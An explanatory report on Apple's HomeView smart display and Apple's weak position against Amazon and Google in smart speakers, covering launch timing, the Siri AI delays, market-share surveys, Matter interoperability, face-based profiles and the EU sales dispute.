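# HomeView and Apple's smart-home rivalry with Amazon Alexa and Google

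## The smart-home market and what Apple launched in October 2026

On 13 October 2026 Apple announced HomeView, a $299 touchscreen for the kitchen counter or the wall that answers spoken questions and controls lights, locks and thermostats. The day's announcements also included a new version of Apple's small speaker, the HomePod mini, a new Apple TV 4K (the box that connects a television to streaming services), and cameras, locks, doorbells and thermostats from LG and Schneider Electric that work with Apple's software. Apple says HomeView will go on sale on 13 November.

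Amazon opened this market in 2014 with the Echo, a speaker built around the voice assistant Alexa, and Google followed in 2016 with Google Home. Apple announced its own speaker, the HomePod, in June 2017 and began selling it in 2018. Apple's announcement, *HomePod reinvents music in the home* (2017), focused on sound quality and the Apple Music subscription meant to go with the speaker. The HomePod never gained more than a small share of the market.

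The market was also not growing when Apple returned to it. Fried (2026) reports in *Apple bets AI can finally make us want a smart home* that US smart-speaker sales fell 9% in 2024 and another 7% in 2025, according to the research firm Circana, which left them about 15% below their 2023 level. Speakers with screens also sold poorly, then recovered somewhat in 2026. These figures measure sales in dollars, so cheaper models could explain part of the decline, and they don't show how many households still use speakers they bought earlier. Still, Circana's Paul Gagnon told Fried that the smart home had been stuck in an "early adopters phase" for quite a while.

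### What went on sale, and when

Apple spread the launch over several months, mostly because of Siri AI, the new version of its assistant. Apple introduced Siri AI in June 2026, released it for its existing devices on 14 September, and included it on HomeView from the first day. According to MacRumors' *Apple HomeView*, sales began in the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, India and Singapore, with resellers handling South Africa. Apple left out the European Union because HomeView depends on Siri AI, which at first worked on the device only in English.

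The new HomePod mini reached shops earlier, on 30 October, but with the old Siri. MacRumors' *Apple Says HomePod Mini 2 Won't Support Siri AI Right Away* (2026) reported that Apple promised the new assistant only in a future software update. A test version arrived at the start of December, and Pandey (2026), in *HomePod mini 2's biggest missing feature finally arrives in beta*, expected the full release later that month. The speaker costs $149. Its predecessor sold for $99 until June 2026, when Apple raised the price to $129.

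The new Apple TV 4K went on sale with HomeView on 13 November, and both had Siri AI from the start. Preorders for the LG and Schneider accessories opened the same day, according to *Apple's smart home revolution starts today with HomeView and Apple TV 4K* (Pandey, 2026). Apple calls the accessories the Apple Home Collection, and prices run from $39.95 for a temperature sensor to $399.95 for a camera with floodlights. Deliveries were to begin in December, with some products following in early 2027.

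### The devices and their roles

A smart speaker, such as the Echo or the HomePod, is a loudspeaker with microphones and a voice assistant. A smart display, such as HomeView, Amazon's Echo Show or Google's Nest Hub, adds a touchscreen. People use these devices to control accessories such as bulbs, locks, thermostats, blinds and cameras, many of them made by companies that have no assistant of their own.

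A home hub connects the two. This always-on device links the accessories, runs the household's automatic rules and lets the owner reach the home from outside. On Apple Home, Apple's smart-home platform (which developers know by its older name, HomeKit), a HomePod, HomePod mini, Apple TV 4K or HomeView can serve as the hub, according to Apple's *Home app* page, so no dedicated hub is needed. An iPhone can't do this alone because it leaves the house with its owner.

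A house can have several hubs. According to Eve, an accessory maker, they all connect to the accessories within range, but only one handles remote access and runs the rules. The Home app marks that one "Connected" and the others "Standby".

Those rules are called automations, and they make accessories act without a command, for example by turning on a light at sunset. According to Apple's HomePod guide, the trigger in Apple Home can be a time of day, the user's location or the action of another accessory, such as a sensor. HomeView and the new HomePod mini both contain temperature and humidity sensors, so a fan can turn on when the kitchen gets warm. A scene groups the settings of several accessories under one name, such as a "good night" scene that might lock the door and switch off every lamp.

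### The path of one command

Suppose that someone in the kitchen says to a HomeView: "Siri, lock the front door."

Four beamforming microphones, at the front, rear, left and right, pick up sound, and software compares their signals to favour the direction of the voice. The device checks incoming sound for the wake word, "Siri", and treats what follows as a request. All of this happens in the home. A running tap or loud music can drown out the wake word, and a similar word on television can set the assistant off by mistake.

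The assistant then has to turn the sound into words, and the words into an instruction that names one accessory and one action. HomeView handles some requests itself on an A18 chip, the processor in the iPhone 16, and sends the rest to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI requests that a device can't process alone. MacRumors doesn't explain which requests go where, so a short command for a lock might be processed in either place.

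The HomePod mini has a weaker chip and relies more on other machines. After the wake word, it sends data to Apple's servers under an encrypted, anonymous identifier, according to MacRumors' *HomePod mini 2*. Siri AI on the speaker also uses the processing power of a connected iPhone or other device that can run Apple's AI models. Amazon and Google built their original assistants around their own servers. When a company's servers interpret a command, a broken internet connection or an outage at the company stops it, even if the speaker and the lock are three metres apart. The assistant can also misunderstand a command, for instance when a house has both a "front door" and a "front gate".

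HomeView also tries to recognise who is speaking by face and voice. It does this on the device and uses the result to protect messages, calendars and other personal data. Guests can still control accessories, so a visitor should be able to ask HomeView to lock the door.

Once the instruction is settled, the hub matches "front door" to a particular lock and sends that lock an encrypted message. HomeView is itself a hub, so this step can happen inside the same device. The step fails if someone has unplugged the hub, and a software problem alone can also make it fail. In 2022 Apple introduced a new technical design for Apple Home, and in February 2026 it ended support for the old one. Some people who missed the 10 February deadline found that the Home app no longer worked, according to MacRumors' *Apple Home* news page, although nothing was wrong with their locks or networks.

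The message travels the last few metres to the lock by radio. A motor turns the bolt, the lock reports its new state to the hub, and Siri confirms. This step can fail if the battery is flat, the signal is weak, or the door isn't fully shut. If the door is ajar, the bolt either hits the frame or extends into the air, and if it extends, a basic lock will still report "locked". The LG deadbolt in Apple's new range has a sensor to detect this.

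Speech is the most fragile way to lock the door because it takes the most steps. An automation that locks it at eleven each night starts at the hub and needs no speech. A tap in the Home app from an office across town goes through the internet and then the hub, but there is no spoken command to interpret.

A better assistant directly improves only one step, interpreting the request. Siri AI may understand "I think I left the front open, can you sort it out", which the old Siri would not have, but the command will still fail if the lock's battery is dead. Gagnon hopes AI will do more than improve conversation, and told Fried that he was interested in devices that can "solve their own problems and work together". An assistant that noticed a failing battery or a dropped connection and told the owner what to do would help with the steps that don't depend on language.

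### Matter, Thread and the cost of changing platform

For years, accessory makers had to adapt each product separately to Apple's, Amazon's and Google's systems, and buyers had to check the packaging for the right logo. The industry responded with Matter, a shared standard that the Connectivity Standards Alliance publishes and all three companies support. Matter defines the format of messages between controllers and accessories, so a lock receives the same command and reports its status in the same way whether the user asked Siri or Alexa.

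Matter can run over Wi-Fi or over Thread, a low-power wireless mesh network. Thread accessories on mains power relay messages for other devices, so a lock at the far end of a hallway can reach the hub through a smart plug halfway along it. A border router, such as the HomePod mini, connects the mesh to the home's ordinary network. MacRumors' *Matter 1.4 Brings Support for New Devices and Easier Integration* (2024) reported that version 1.4 allowed certified Wi-Fi routers to do this too. Apple still tells users they must set up one of its own hubs before they can add any Matter accessory to the Home app.

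In practice, the sharing has been patchy. Border routers from different manufacturers tended to create separate Thread networks in the same house, each with its own gaps in coverage. Thread 1.4, which Apple adopted in tvOS 27, the 2026 Apple TV software, lets a new device join the existing network. Matter had a related problem, since owners who wanted to use a bulb with two platforms had to set it up twice. Matter 1.6, which the alliance announced in June 2026, adds a feature called Joint Fabric that lets several platforms manage one network together. An accessory that joins once is then available to all of them, which would most help couples with one iPhone and one Android phone.

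They may have to wait, because Apple belongs to the alliance but has been slow to add new versions of Matter to its products. MacRumors' *Matter 1.6 Announced With NFC Setup, Cross-Ecosystem Device Sharing, and Smarter Thermostats* (2026) noted that Apple Home still lacked some features of version 1.4, which was by then more than a year and a half old. For example, when the accessory maker Aqara began selling the world's first Matter-certified camera, Andrew O'Hara wrote on AppleInsider's *Apple Home* page that its Matter support meant very little to Apple users for now.

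A household that moves from Alexa to Apple can keep its Matter bulbs, plugs and lock, which is a real saving when a single lock can cost $350. An Echo does not run Siri, so the household needs at least one Apple device to act as a hub, and HomeView also requires a recent iPhone or iPad. Someone has to rebuild the automations and scenes by hand and invite the other members of the household again. Camera recordings and the subscription behind them stay with the old platform, and functions that a company builds outside the Matter standard don't carry over either.

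Matter makes it cheaper for an Alexa household to try HomeView and for an Apple household to leave. Apple has fewer homes to lose than its rivals, so it stands to gain more from cheaper switching, which makes its slowness a little odd.

### How each company earns from the home

Apple earns money mainly by selling devices and then selling services to their owners. HomeView's $299 price has to cover its costs, but because many of its functions depend on an iPhone, it also gives owners a reason to buy another iPhone. Apple also earns from services such as Apple Music, which starts at $11.99 a month. One of the AI features Apple added to its Home app in 2026 writes descriptions of security camera footage. It requires an iCloud+ storage plan, at $9.99 a month for one camera or $59.99 for five.

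Amazon is primarily a retailer, and it can make money from an Echo after selling it if the owner orders goods through it, sees advertisements on its screen or keeps paying for Prime partly because of it. Prime, Amazon's membership programme, includes the new Alexa+ assistant. Amazon therefore had reason to sell speakers cheaply and put them in as many rooms as possible. But people mostly ask speakers for music, timers and the weather, and Amazon earns nothing when someone sets a timer.

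Google makes most of its money from advertising. A speaker in the home keeps people using Google's search engine, YouTube and other services, but a spoken answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of results. Google therefore also sells subscriptions for camera recordings and for the fuller version of its home assistant.

These differences affect both prices and what counts as success for each company. Amazon and Google can accept a thin margin on a speaker if the household spends money with them later. Apple is less able to do that. It raised the price of its cheapest speaker by half within five months, in a market where sales had fallen for two consecutive years. It therefore depends more than its rivals on people wanting the device enough to pay for it.

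## HomePod's small share and the display that waited for Siri

The original HomePod went on sale in February 2018 at $349. Apple had promised it for 2017 but postponed it without giving a specific reason, as 9to5Mac's *Apple’s HomePod is now available to preorder, first orders arriving February 9* (2018) noted, so it missed the Christmas shopping season. The speaker launched first in the US, the UK and Australia, while buyers in France and Germany had to wait until the spring, according to Apple's *HomePod arrives February 9, available to order this Friday* (2018).

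### HomePod prices from 2018 to 2026

Apple cut the full-size HomePod's price to $299 in April 2019 and discontinued it in March 2021. It had introduced the HomePod mini at $99 in October 2020, and for almost two years the mini was the only HomePod it sold. In February 2023 a second full-size HomePod went on sale, again at $299. The extra $200 paid for bigger, better sound from several tweeters and woofers, but both speakers had the same Siri, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announced the HomePod Mini Four Years Ago Today* (2024).

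The cheapest HomePod now costs $149, after two price increases in 2026. The extra money mainly buys a newer chip, the S10 instead of the S5, which makes Siri AI possible. Lovejoy (2026), in *Apple website suggested Siri AI may be coming to full size HomePods*, reported that the first-generation mini will not get the new assistant. That includes the ones Apple sold for $129 in the summer of 2026. In October, it was less clear whether existing full-size HomePods would get Siri AI. A leaker had spotted two clues on Apple's website that they might, but Lovejoy warned that Apple could have put the clues there by mistake.

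### What the ownership surveys count

Much of the evidence on Apple's share comes from Consumer Intelligence Research Partners (CIRP), an American firm that surveys people about the devices they own. CIRP estimated that at the end of June 2018, less than five months after the HomePod's release, Apple had 6% of the US market, against 70% for Amazon and 24% for Google. These are shares of the installed base, meaning every speaker in use, according to AppleWorld.Today's *CIRP*. CIRP's co-founder Josh Lowitz called Apple's 6% a "small but meaningful share", as quoted by Reisinger (2018) in *Apple’s HomePod Is Starting to Capture More Smart Speaker Market Share*.

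The installed base of smart speakers grew from 36 million to 66 million during 2018, iClarified reported, and the split was still 70% Amazon, 24% Google and 6% Apple. Six percent of 66 million is about four million HomePods, all sold since February. Apple therefore supplied roughly 13% of that year's growth, about twice its share of the total. Had it kept that pace, its share of speakers in use would have passed 9% by the middle of 2021.

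CIRP surveyed 500 smart speaker owners in the first week of July 2021 and estimated that Americans had 126 million of the devices, according to MacRumors' *Apple Remains 'Largely Absent' in U.S. Smart Speaker Market* (2021). Amazon made over two-thirds of them and Google about a quarter, leaving Apple and Facebook to share the rest. Lowitz now said that Apple had "failed to make meaningful inroads".

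In the same survey, about 20 million households had more than one Echo. They made up 43% of Echo owners, which implies some 47 million Echo households in all. The same calculation gives about 21 million for Google. Amazon's lead over Google was a little over two to one in households but closer to three to one in devices. Only two million households had more than one HomePod.

Later figures give each company's share of smart-speaker owners. Among owners who had bought a device in the year to June 2024, CIRP put Amazon at 71%, Google at 23% and Apple at 6%, according to AppleInsider's *Why Apple's smart home speaker dreams are still falling short*. On the day of the HomeView announcement, *Apple challenges Amazon's Echo and Ring with its new smart home lineup* (Bishop, 2026) gave Apple 7% of US smart-speaker owners and Amazon about two-thirds.

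| Period | What the figure counts | Amazon | Google | Apple | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2018 | Speakers in use | 70% | 24% | 6% | Reisinger |
| December 2018 | Speakers in use | 70% | 24% | 6% | iClarified |
| June 2021 | Speakers in use | Over two-thirds | About a quarter | Small remainder, shared with Facebook | MacRumors |
| Year to June 2024 | Owners who bought in that year | 71% | 23% | 6% | AppleInsider |
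| October 2026 (date of report) | Owners | About two-thirds | Not given | 7% | Bishop |

The rise from 6% to 7% means very little, because the two figures measure different things and a survey of 500 people could easily put a true share of 6% anywhere between 4% and 8%. The data give only a rough estimate of Apple's share, but however it was counted, it stayed in single digits for eight years, while Amazon held about two-thirds of the market or slightly more.

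### Apple customers who own an Echo

CIRP also runs a separate quarterly survey of people who have just bought an iPhone, iPad, Mac or Apple Watch. These should be the easiest customers for Apple to win, but in the year to June 2024 only 13% of them owned a HomePod, while about 40% owned an Echo and 19% a Google speaker, according to AppleInsider. Another 42% had no smart speaker. (The figures add up to more than 100% because some people own several brands.) Among those who had a smart speaker, about two-thirds had an Echo and fewer than a quarter had a HomePod.

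Eighteen months later, little had changed. Levin and Lowitz (2025), in *Smart speaker for a last-minute gift?*, reported that 12% of recent Apple customers owned a HomePod, while more than a third owned an Echo. They recommended the HomePod as a Christmas present because surprisingly few people, even Apple customers, already had one.

The survey measures ownership, so an Echo received in 2017 and kept in a drawer may count as much as one in daily use. It can't show that Apple's customers recently compared the two speakers and chose Amazon's. Still, this is CIRP's most useful finding for judging why the HomePod did badly, because a good explanation has to apply to people who already owned an iPhone.

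### Explanations for the weak sales

The HomePod's dependence on Apple devices only partly explains its small share. Apple's 2018 release, which Notebookcheck (2018) reprinted, listed only iPhones, iPads and the iPod touch as compatible with the HomePod, and Apple (2020) described the HomePod mini as the ultimate smart speaker "for anyone with an Apple device". A household with only Android phones had no reason to consider either speaker. This limits Apple's potential share of the whole market, but it can't explain why about seven in eight recent Apple buyers had no HomePod.

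Price better explains HomePod's small share. Lowitz predicted after the 2018 holidays that Apple would probably not gain much share until it sold something closer to the Echo Dot and Google's Home mini, the cheapest speakers from its two rivals. By mid-2018, the Dot already made up more than half of all Echos in use, and the Home mini about 40% of Google's speakers. Low prices also encouraged people to buy second and third speakers for other rooms, which raised both companies' share of the installed base.

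Apple then followed part of Lowitz's advice with the $99 HomePod mini, which still cost about twice the list price of an Echo Dot. CIRP saw little change in Apple's share between 2020 and 2021, but this is weaker evidence against the price explanation than it seems, because the survey of 500 people could have missed a small gain. About 25 million speakers joined the installed base in the year to June 2021. If one in ten had been a HomePod, Apple's share of all speakers in use would have risen by less than a percentage point, too little for the survey to detect. The 2024 figure is stronger evidence because it covers recent buyers, only 6% of whom chose Apple after the $99 model had been on sale for nearly four years.

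Critics also blamed Siri. The day after the HomePod's release, Fortune (2018) questioned whether Apple could compete with an assistant that didn't work as well as Alexa or Google Assistant. Owners made the same complaint for years. The most popular reader comment under MacRumors' 2021 report blamed Siri, and one AppleInsider reader, who otherwise bought only Apple products, wrote that he would happily replace his Echo Dots with HomePod minis if Siri were better. People who comment on Apple news sites aren't typical buyers, but their complaints carry some weight because the higher price and the need for an iPhone should have deterred them least. Another reader of the same AppleInsider article said that Siri handled timers, the weather and music without fault, and many people use a speaker for little else.

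The shortage of accessories probably mattered to fewer people. AppleInsider pointed to Apple's strict requirements for makers of HomeKit products, which would have discouraged anyone who wanted a wide choice of locks and lights. But it also observed that many owners prefer playing music or checking the weather to running a complex automated home. Matter made many more accessories work with Apple Home after it arrived in late 2022, yet Apple's share of recent buyers in 2024 was no higher than its share of speakers in 2018.

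The Home app has been unreliable at times, but its failures since 2022 can't explain HomePod's small share, which was already 6% in 2018. Apple withdrew the 2022 redesign of Apple Home for several months after users reported failures, and the forced move to it in February 2026 caused more. These failures may have driven some owners away or stopped them recommending the speaker to friends.

Another explanation is that Amazon entered the market first. The Echo had been on sale for more than three years when the HomePod appeared, and AppleInsider argued that people tend to stick with the smart-home system they have. Someone with three Echos and a set of lights that respond to Alexa has little reason to switch, even if they own an iPhone. This explanation fits the survey of Apple customers well, and Amazon's head start would have held Apple back even with a good assistant.

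The evidence fits a late start and a weak Siri better than it fits price alone, though the surveys didn't cover why people chose one speaker over another. Sales of the new HomePod mini should help separate the effects of Siri and price, the two problems Apple could address, because Apple improved Siri and raised the price in 2026. If Siri was the main thing keeping iPhone owners away, the new mini should outsell the old one despite costing $50 more than the original did, but if price was the main obstacle, it should sell worse.

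### A display that was ready before its assistant

Apple had working HomeView hardware two years before the device went on sale. MacRumors' *Apple's Long-Delayed HomeView Was Already Being Tested in 2024* (2026) described a document from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator that approves devices with radios, showing that the display was tested in October 2024. The device was running what would now be HomeView software version 18. Its A18 processor is consistent with that date, since the chip first appeared in the iPhone 16 in September 2024.

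A regulatory test of this kind is good evidence that Apple had a physical device with working radios, but it doesn't indicate whether the software was ready or when Apple planned to start selling the device.

Two news outlets reported similar launch dates, both from unnamed sources. In September 2024, sources told the news site 9to5Mac that Apple was aiming for spring 2025 but might change its plans, according to MacDailyNews (2024). Two months later, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported a target of March 2025, according to *Apple explains why HomeView couldn’t launch until now* (Christoffel, 2026). Tests in October would fit a launch the following spring.

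The new Siri was also late. Apple previewed it in June 2024 at WWDC, its annual developer conference, and promised it would use personal context, meaning the user's own messages, calendar and app data. In March 2025, when the display was supposed to appear, Apple said the features would take longer than it had thought and that it expected to release them "in the coming year". It later confirmed that this meant 2026, according to TechRadar's *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*.

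According to 9to5Mac, Gurman then reported that Apple had also postponed the display because it relied partly on the delayed Siri features. Some Apple employees were reportedly already testing it at home, and AppleInsider relayed a rumour of a release in the second half of 2025. In July, Burkhardt (2025), in *Apple's all-new smart home hub is no longer likely to launch*, relayed a report that Apple would probably not release it that year.

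On 9 March 2026, Bloomberg's *Apple Postpones Smart Home Display Launch as It Waits for New AI* (2026) reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that Apple had already moved the display, code-named J490, from spring 2025 to March 2026 and was now postponing it until later in the year. The reason was again Siri, which Bloomberg described as an integral part of the display's interface. According to Cult of Mac's summary of Gurman's reporting, the hardware had been finished for several months.

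Apple finally introduced Siri AI that June. Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) noted that Apple had built it in partnership with Google and that rivals had already moved on to agents, AI tools that carry out tasks in other software. In July, MacRumors' *All-New Apple Home Hub Reportedly Launching as Soon as October* reported that Gurman now expected the display between October and early 2027, a forecast that, unlike earlier ones, proved correct.

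Software on the finished product supports part of this history. HomeView left the factory with version 26.5, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple's HomeView software indicates how long the company delayed its release* (2026), and the matching iPhone software came out on 11 May 2026. Owners had to install version 27.2 during setup, and that version contains a hidden graphic named "HomeView Software 26". Apple used the number 26 for the software generation it released in autumn 2025 and replaced in autumn 2026, so the graphic suggests that Apple once expected to launch the display during that period. A March 2026 launch would have fallen within that period.

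The factory software fits less well with a separate report that finished displays sat in warehouses for most of a year. Version 26.5 was only about six months old when HomeView went on sale, so either the displays carrying it left the factory in about May or later, or Apple updated older stock before shipping it. The report may still be true of some units.

None of these technical traces shows what caused the delay. MacRumors called the FCC document the clearest evidence yet that HomeView had been waiting for Siri AI, but that is an inference from the dates. The direct claim comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and many of the other reports repeat Bloomberg, so the number of reports adds little support.

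Apple's managers came closest to confirming that the display had waited for Siri when they told The Verge in October 2026 why HomeView was arriving now. They presented Siri AI's conversational ability and use of personal context as essential to the device, Christoffel reported. Apfelpage, a German site about Apple, treated the interview as official confirmation. But in the remark it quoted, Lilian Rincon, a vice-president of product marketing at Apple, only praised the ability to ask Siri in ordinary language to change the thermostat. That explains why Apple wanted the new assistant on the display but doesn't establish that the display was finished and waiting for it.

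Apple's decisions at launch also suggest that Siri delayed the display. Apple began selling the new HomePod mini without Siri AI, but it is holding HomeView back from the European Union until it enables the assistant there under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest technology platforms. Apfelpage inferred that Apple saw little point in selling the display there without Siri AI. Other problems could have added to the delay, but Siri is the only cause supported by unnamed sources, the dates and Apple's conduct.

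Apple's display launched about 20 months later than first planned. Amazon introduced Alexa+ in that time, and by August 2026 Amazon accounted for 78% of recent smart-display purchases, according to Parks Associates research in Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). An earlier launch might not have taken much of that business, because in the spring of 2025 Apple would have had to sell its display with the old Siri, which had already failed to interest most iPhone owners in a HomePod.

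## HomeView: what it does, what it needs from an iPhone and how it tested

HomeView comes in countertop and wall-mounted versions, at $299 each. Both have a 7-inch square touchscreen and an A18 chip and run on mains power. Anyone in the house can use a HomeView to ask questions or turn on the lights, but it shows a person's messages and calendar only if that person has a recent iPhone or iPad nearby.

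### The counter version and the wall version

On the counter version, a steel hinge joins the screen to a domed aluminium base with speakers inside. The screen housing is 5.73 inches square and 0.39 inches thick. Snell (2026) thought the whole device looked like an extremely tiny iMac (*HomeView review*). The box includes a 30W power adapter and a USB-C cable.

The wall version lacks the base and its extra speaker hardware. Its display has two full-range drivers, and Apple promises "rich audio" from it, but the counter version is probably better for a buyer who mainly wants music. The wall version also needs one of three mounts that Schneider Home sells separately, starting at $59.95, according to *Apple HomeView smart home hub review* (Horaczek, 2026). With a mount, it costs at least $358.95. The cheapest mount also needs a power adapter of at least 20W, which the buyer has to supply.

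The screen adjusts its brightness to the room, from 500 nits in a sunny kitchen down to 0.3 nits on a bedside table. The lower figure is a record for any Apple product, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says HomeView Sets New Record in Design-Focused Interview* (2026). The layout also changes with distance, showing a few large items to someone across the room and more detail as they come closer.

A square screen suits clocks, album covers and light controls better than films. A square screen with a 7-inch diagonal is about five inches on each side, so a widescreen film fills little more than half of it and looks about as big as it would on a large phone.

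When nobody is using it, HomeView shows a "face", Apple's word for a full-screen page such as a clock, a slideshow or a view from a security camera. Owners swipe sideways to change faces. One face features Snoopy, and another, called Flow, shows abstract art that moves when people do. Snell's favourite was the Photos face, which shuffles pictures from an iCloud library. HomeView also has apps for music, podcasts, video calls, recipes, timers and the smart home.

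### From the household screen to a personal one

Anyone can walk up to a kitchen display, so one that shows messages needs a way to tell who is looking. HomeView's camera identifies the person in front of it, and that person's iPhone or iPad confirms the identity.

Each member of the household first pairs an iPhone or iPad with HomeView, which can recognise up to six people. Until it recognises one of them, it shows only what the household shares, such as photo albums, music and light controls. Guests see the same screen.

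When someone approaches, HomeView compares their face with those it knows. *Apple's New HomeView Needs an iPhone 15 Pro or Newer* (Blake, 2026) reports that HomeView doesn't use Face ID, the system that maps a face in three dimensions to unlock an iPhone, citing what Apple's representatives told the blogger John Gruber. HomeView therefore also checks for the person's paired iPhone or iPad, which must be present and recently unlocked, according to the Apple release reprinted in MacDailyNews' *Apple HomeView available today* (2026). If both checks pass, the household screen changes to that person's own Home Screen, with their apps, widgets and content from Messages, FaceTime, Calendar, Reminders and Find My, Apple's app for locating people and belongings.

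HomeView does have to recognise a face before it shows personal data, so the headline of AppleInsider's *No biometrics are needed for HomeView to show a user's personal data* (2026) is slightly overstated. The stricter check happens on the phone, when its owner unlocks it with Face ID or a passcode. HomeView's camera only has to tell apart the few people who live together, which is much easier than keeping out every stranger. If a visitor holds up a photograph of the owner while the owner is at work, nothing personal should appear, because the owner has the phone with them.

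The protection is weaker when everyone is at home. A son could hold his mother's picture up to the kitchen screen while her phone, unlocked two minutes ago, is on the sofa. Whether this works depends partly on how close a phone has to be to count as present. Apple seems to have thought of this case. Chawake (2026) reports in *HomeView anti-spoofing gives face fakers just three strikes* that HomeView tries to detect fake faces and locks a profile after three attempts. Chawake hoped this would stop siblings from spying on each other.

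Levytam (2026) reported in *Apple Explains How HomeView Protects Camera and Microphone Data* that what Apple calls Secure Exclaves protect the comparison of faces and voices inside HomeView. Apple isolates these parts of the system from the main software, so an attacker who took over that software should still not be able to reach them. Because the comparison happens inside HomeView, HomeView must hold the face data at least while making it, but this doesn't show whether the owner's iPhone or iCloud account also has a copy.

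HomeView greets people by name, so its sensors have to work even when nobody is touching the screen. Privacy indicators show when software is using the camera or microphone, but Tom's Guide's *Apple HomeView review* lists the lack of a physical off button for them among its reasons not to buy. The complaint seems reasonable for a device that people may keep beside the bed, because owners have to trust Apple that the indicators are accurate, whereas they could see for themselves that a shutter was closed.

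Apple promises that personal content on a shared HomeView "stays private to each person", but Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who reviewed the device for The Verge, found that this wasn't always true. According to Voorhees (2026), in *Apple HomeView Review Roundup*, signing in was clunky at times, and HomeView sometimes left personal information such as text messages on the screen after she had walked away, where someone else could read it. HomeView had opened the right profile but failed to close it when she left. Apple could make the screen lock sooner, but then a cook who turned to the stove for a minute would have to go through the clunky sign-in again.

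### What each person's phone makes possible

The phone that confirms a person's identity has to be an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, according to Blake. The 15 Pro is also the oldest iPhone that runs Apple Intelligence. The ordinary iPhone 15, released on the same day in 2023, doesn't qualify. An iPad that runs Apple Intelligence can be used instead of a phone.

The table shows what a person can do with a HomeView, depending on the phone they own. The first column applies if someone else in the home has already set the device up.

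| Task | No Apple device | Older iPhone | iPhone with Apple Intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set up a HomeView | No | Yes, with a compatible model | Yes |
| Ask Siri AI general questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control lights and other accessories | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Play shared music and see shared albums | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Get a personal Home Screen by face | No | No | Yes |
| See their own messages, calendar and reminders | No | No | Yes |
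| Get answers that draw on personal context | No | No | Yes |
| Have Siri AI take action across their apps | No | No | Yes |

Someone with an older iPhone can set up HomeView but otherwise gets little more from it than a guest does. In a family of four with one recent iPhone, HomeView would be a personal device for that phone's owner and a shared kitchen screen for the other three. It would also be just a shared screen for a child who has no phone or has inherited an old one.

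For people with the right phone, HomeView becomes more useful the more Apple services they use. For example, Siri AI can answer a personal question such as "when is my sister's train?" only if the sister's message is in Apple's Messages app or the train is in a calendar that the iPhone can read. Video calls run on FaceTime. The Photos face and conversations with Siri both draw on iCloud, and people can start a conversation on HomeView and continue it in the Siri app on an iPhone or a Mac. Siri AI can also find a person's playlists in Apple Music. Most of this material is already on the phone, so a new owner doesn't have to enter it again.

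It also makes leaving Apple harder. Someone who replaces their iPhone with an Android phone loses their profile on the kitchen screen, and a household that replaces HomeView loses the screen where everyone is used to seeing their messages. No standard like Matter covers years of messages or the assistant that can search them. I expect this to help Apple keep existing customers more than it helps sell new phones.

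Few people will buy a new phone just to see their calendar on a $299 display, though the feature may sway someone whose phone is already due for replacement.

HomeView requires a recent iPhone, which shrinks its market, but this may not be what limits sales, since the HomePod did not attract most of Apple's own customers.

A household with only Android phones can't set up a HomeView unless it also owns a compatible iPad, so it has almost no reason to buy one. In a mixed household, the partner with the Android phone can set a timer, ask about the weather, play shared music and turn off the lights. But that partner's appointments won't appear under their own profile, and Siri AI can't look through their messages. A mixed household that wants a kitchen screen to show the whole family's plans for the day would see only some of them on a HomeView.

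### Apps, language and daily limits

HomeView has no App Store. It uses CarPlay, the system that puts iPhone apps on a car's dashboard, to show some third-party apps running on the owner's phone. Snell found that these looked like something from a car, while other apps seemed to come from an iPad or an Apple TV. Using CarPlay gave Apple some third-party apps at launch without asking developers to write new ones, but it also makes the display more dependent on the phone. Tom's Guide counted fewer streaming apps than on other smart displays.

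Apple still labels Siri AI on HomeView a beta, or test version (Levytam, 2026, *Apple HomeView Smart Display Now Available for $299*). The assistant works only in English, which helps explain the choice of the seven launch countries, where English is either the main language or widely used.

Siri AI is free, but Apple also sets a daily allowance for requests that need its servers. *Limits Coming to Apple Intelligence and Siri AI for Those Without iCloud+* (Hackett, 2026) reports that Apple calls the allowance generous and pauses "advanced requests" once someone has used it up. Timers, calendar entries and other everyday tasks don't count towards it. From software version 27.3, iCloud+ subscribers can get more.

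An iCloud+ subscription multiplies the free Siri AI allowance by between two and twenty, but Apple hasn't said how big the free allowance is, as Gizchina's *Siri AI Gets a Daily Limit in iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026) pointed out. The limit can also change with the complexity of a request and the load on Apple's servers. In some countries, including the UK, subscribers can't buy a higher limit, and Apple gave no reason, according to AppleInsider's *iCloud+ subscribers get higher Siri AI limits, but not everywhere* (2026).

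These limits could matter more on HomeView than on a phone. Hackett understood each device to have its own limit for each feature. If Apple applies the same rule to a HomeView, up to six people and their guests would share one allowance, and a child who asks a lot of questions could use it up before dinner, though the lights and timers would still work. Most families may never reach the limit, but they can't check that before buying.

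### Why Apple doesn't sell it in the European Union

Apple's dispute with Brussels had already kept software features from Europeans, but HomeView is the first Apple hardware the dispute has kept out of the EU, according to AppleInsider's *Europe's clashing with Apple means no HomeView for the EU* (2026). Apple says this is because Siri AI isn't available on iPhones there.

In its June 2026 statement *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*, Apple blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, which requires it to let competitors use iPhone functions that its own products use. Apple says that under the regulators' reading of the act, any rival assistant would get direct access to people's private data and control over their other apps from the day Siri AI launched, without the protections needed to keep users safe. Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants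 could use the same abilities as Siri AI, and offered to introduce it over 18 months while Siri AI was already on sale. Apple says the European Commission rejected both ideas.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier gave a different account, saying that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", according to Thesis9's *Why Can't You Buy Apple HomeView in the EU?* (2026). He said Apple failed to develop a solution that met European privacy and security standards and then asked for an exemption from its obligations, which the Commission refused. The negotiations were private, so outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth.

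Even if Apple is right about Siri AI on the iPhone, that doesn't mean it had to withhold HomeView in the EU. The law doesn't keep the assistant out altogether, since Siri AI is available there on the Mac and the Vision Pro headset. Without it on their phones, European buyers would lose personal context and perhaps their personal screens, but Apple already sells HomeView to Americans with an iPhone 14, who have roughly the same limits. Apple seems to have decided that a reduced HomeView was acceptable for some customers in a country, but not for all of them.

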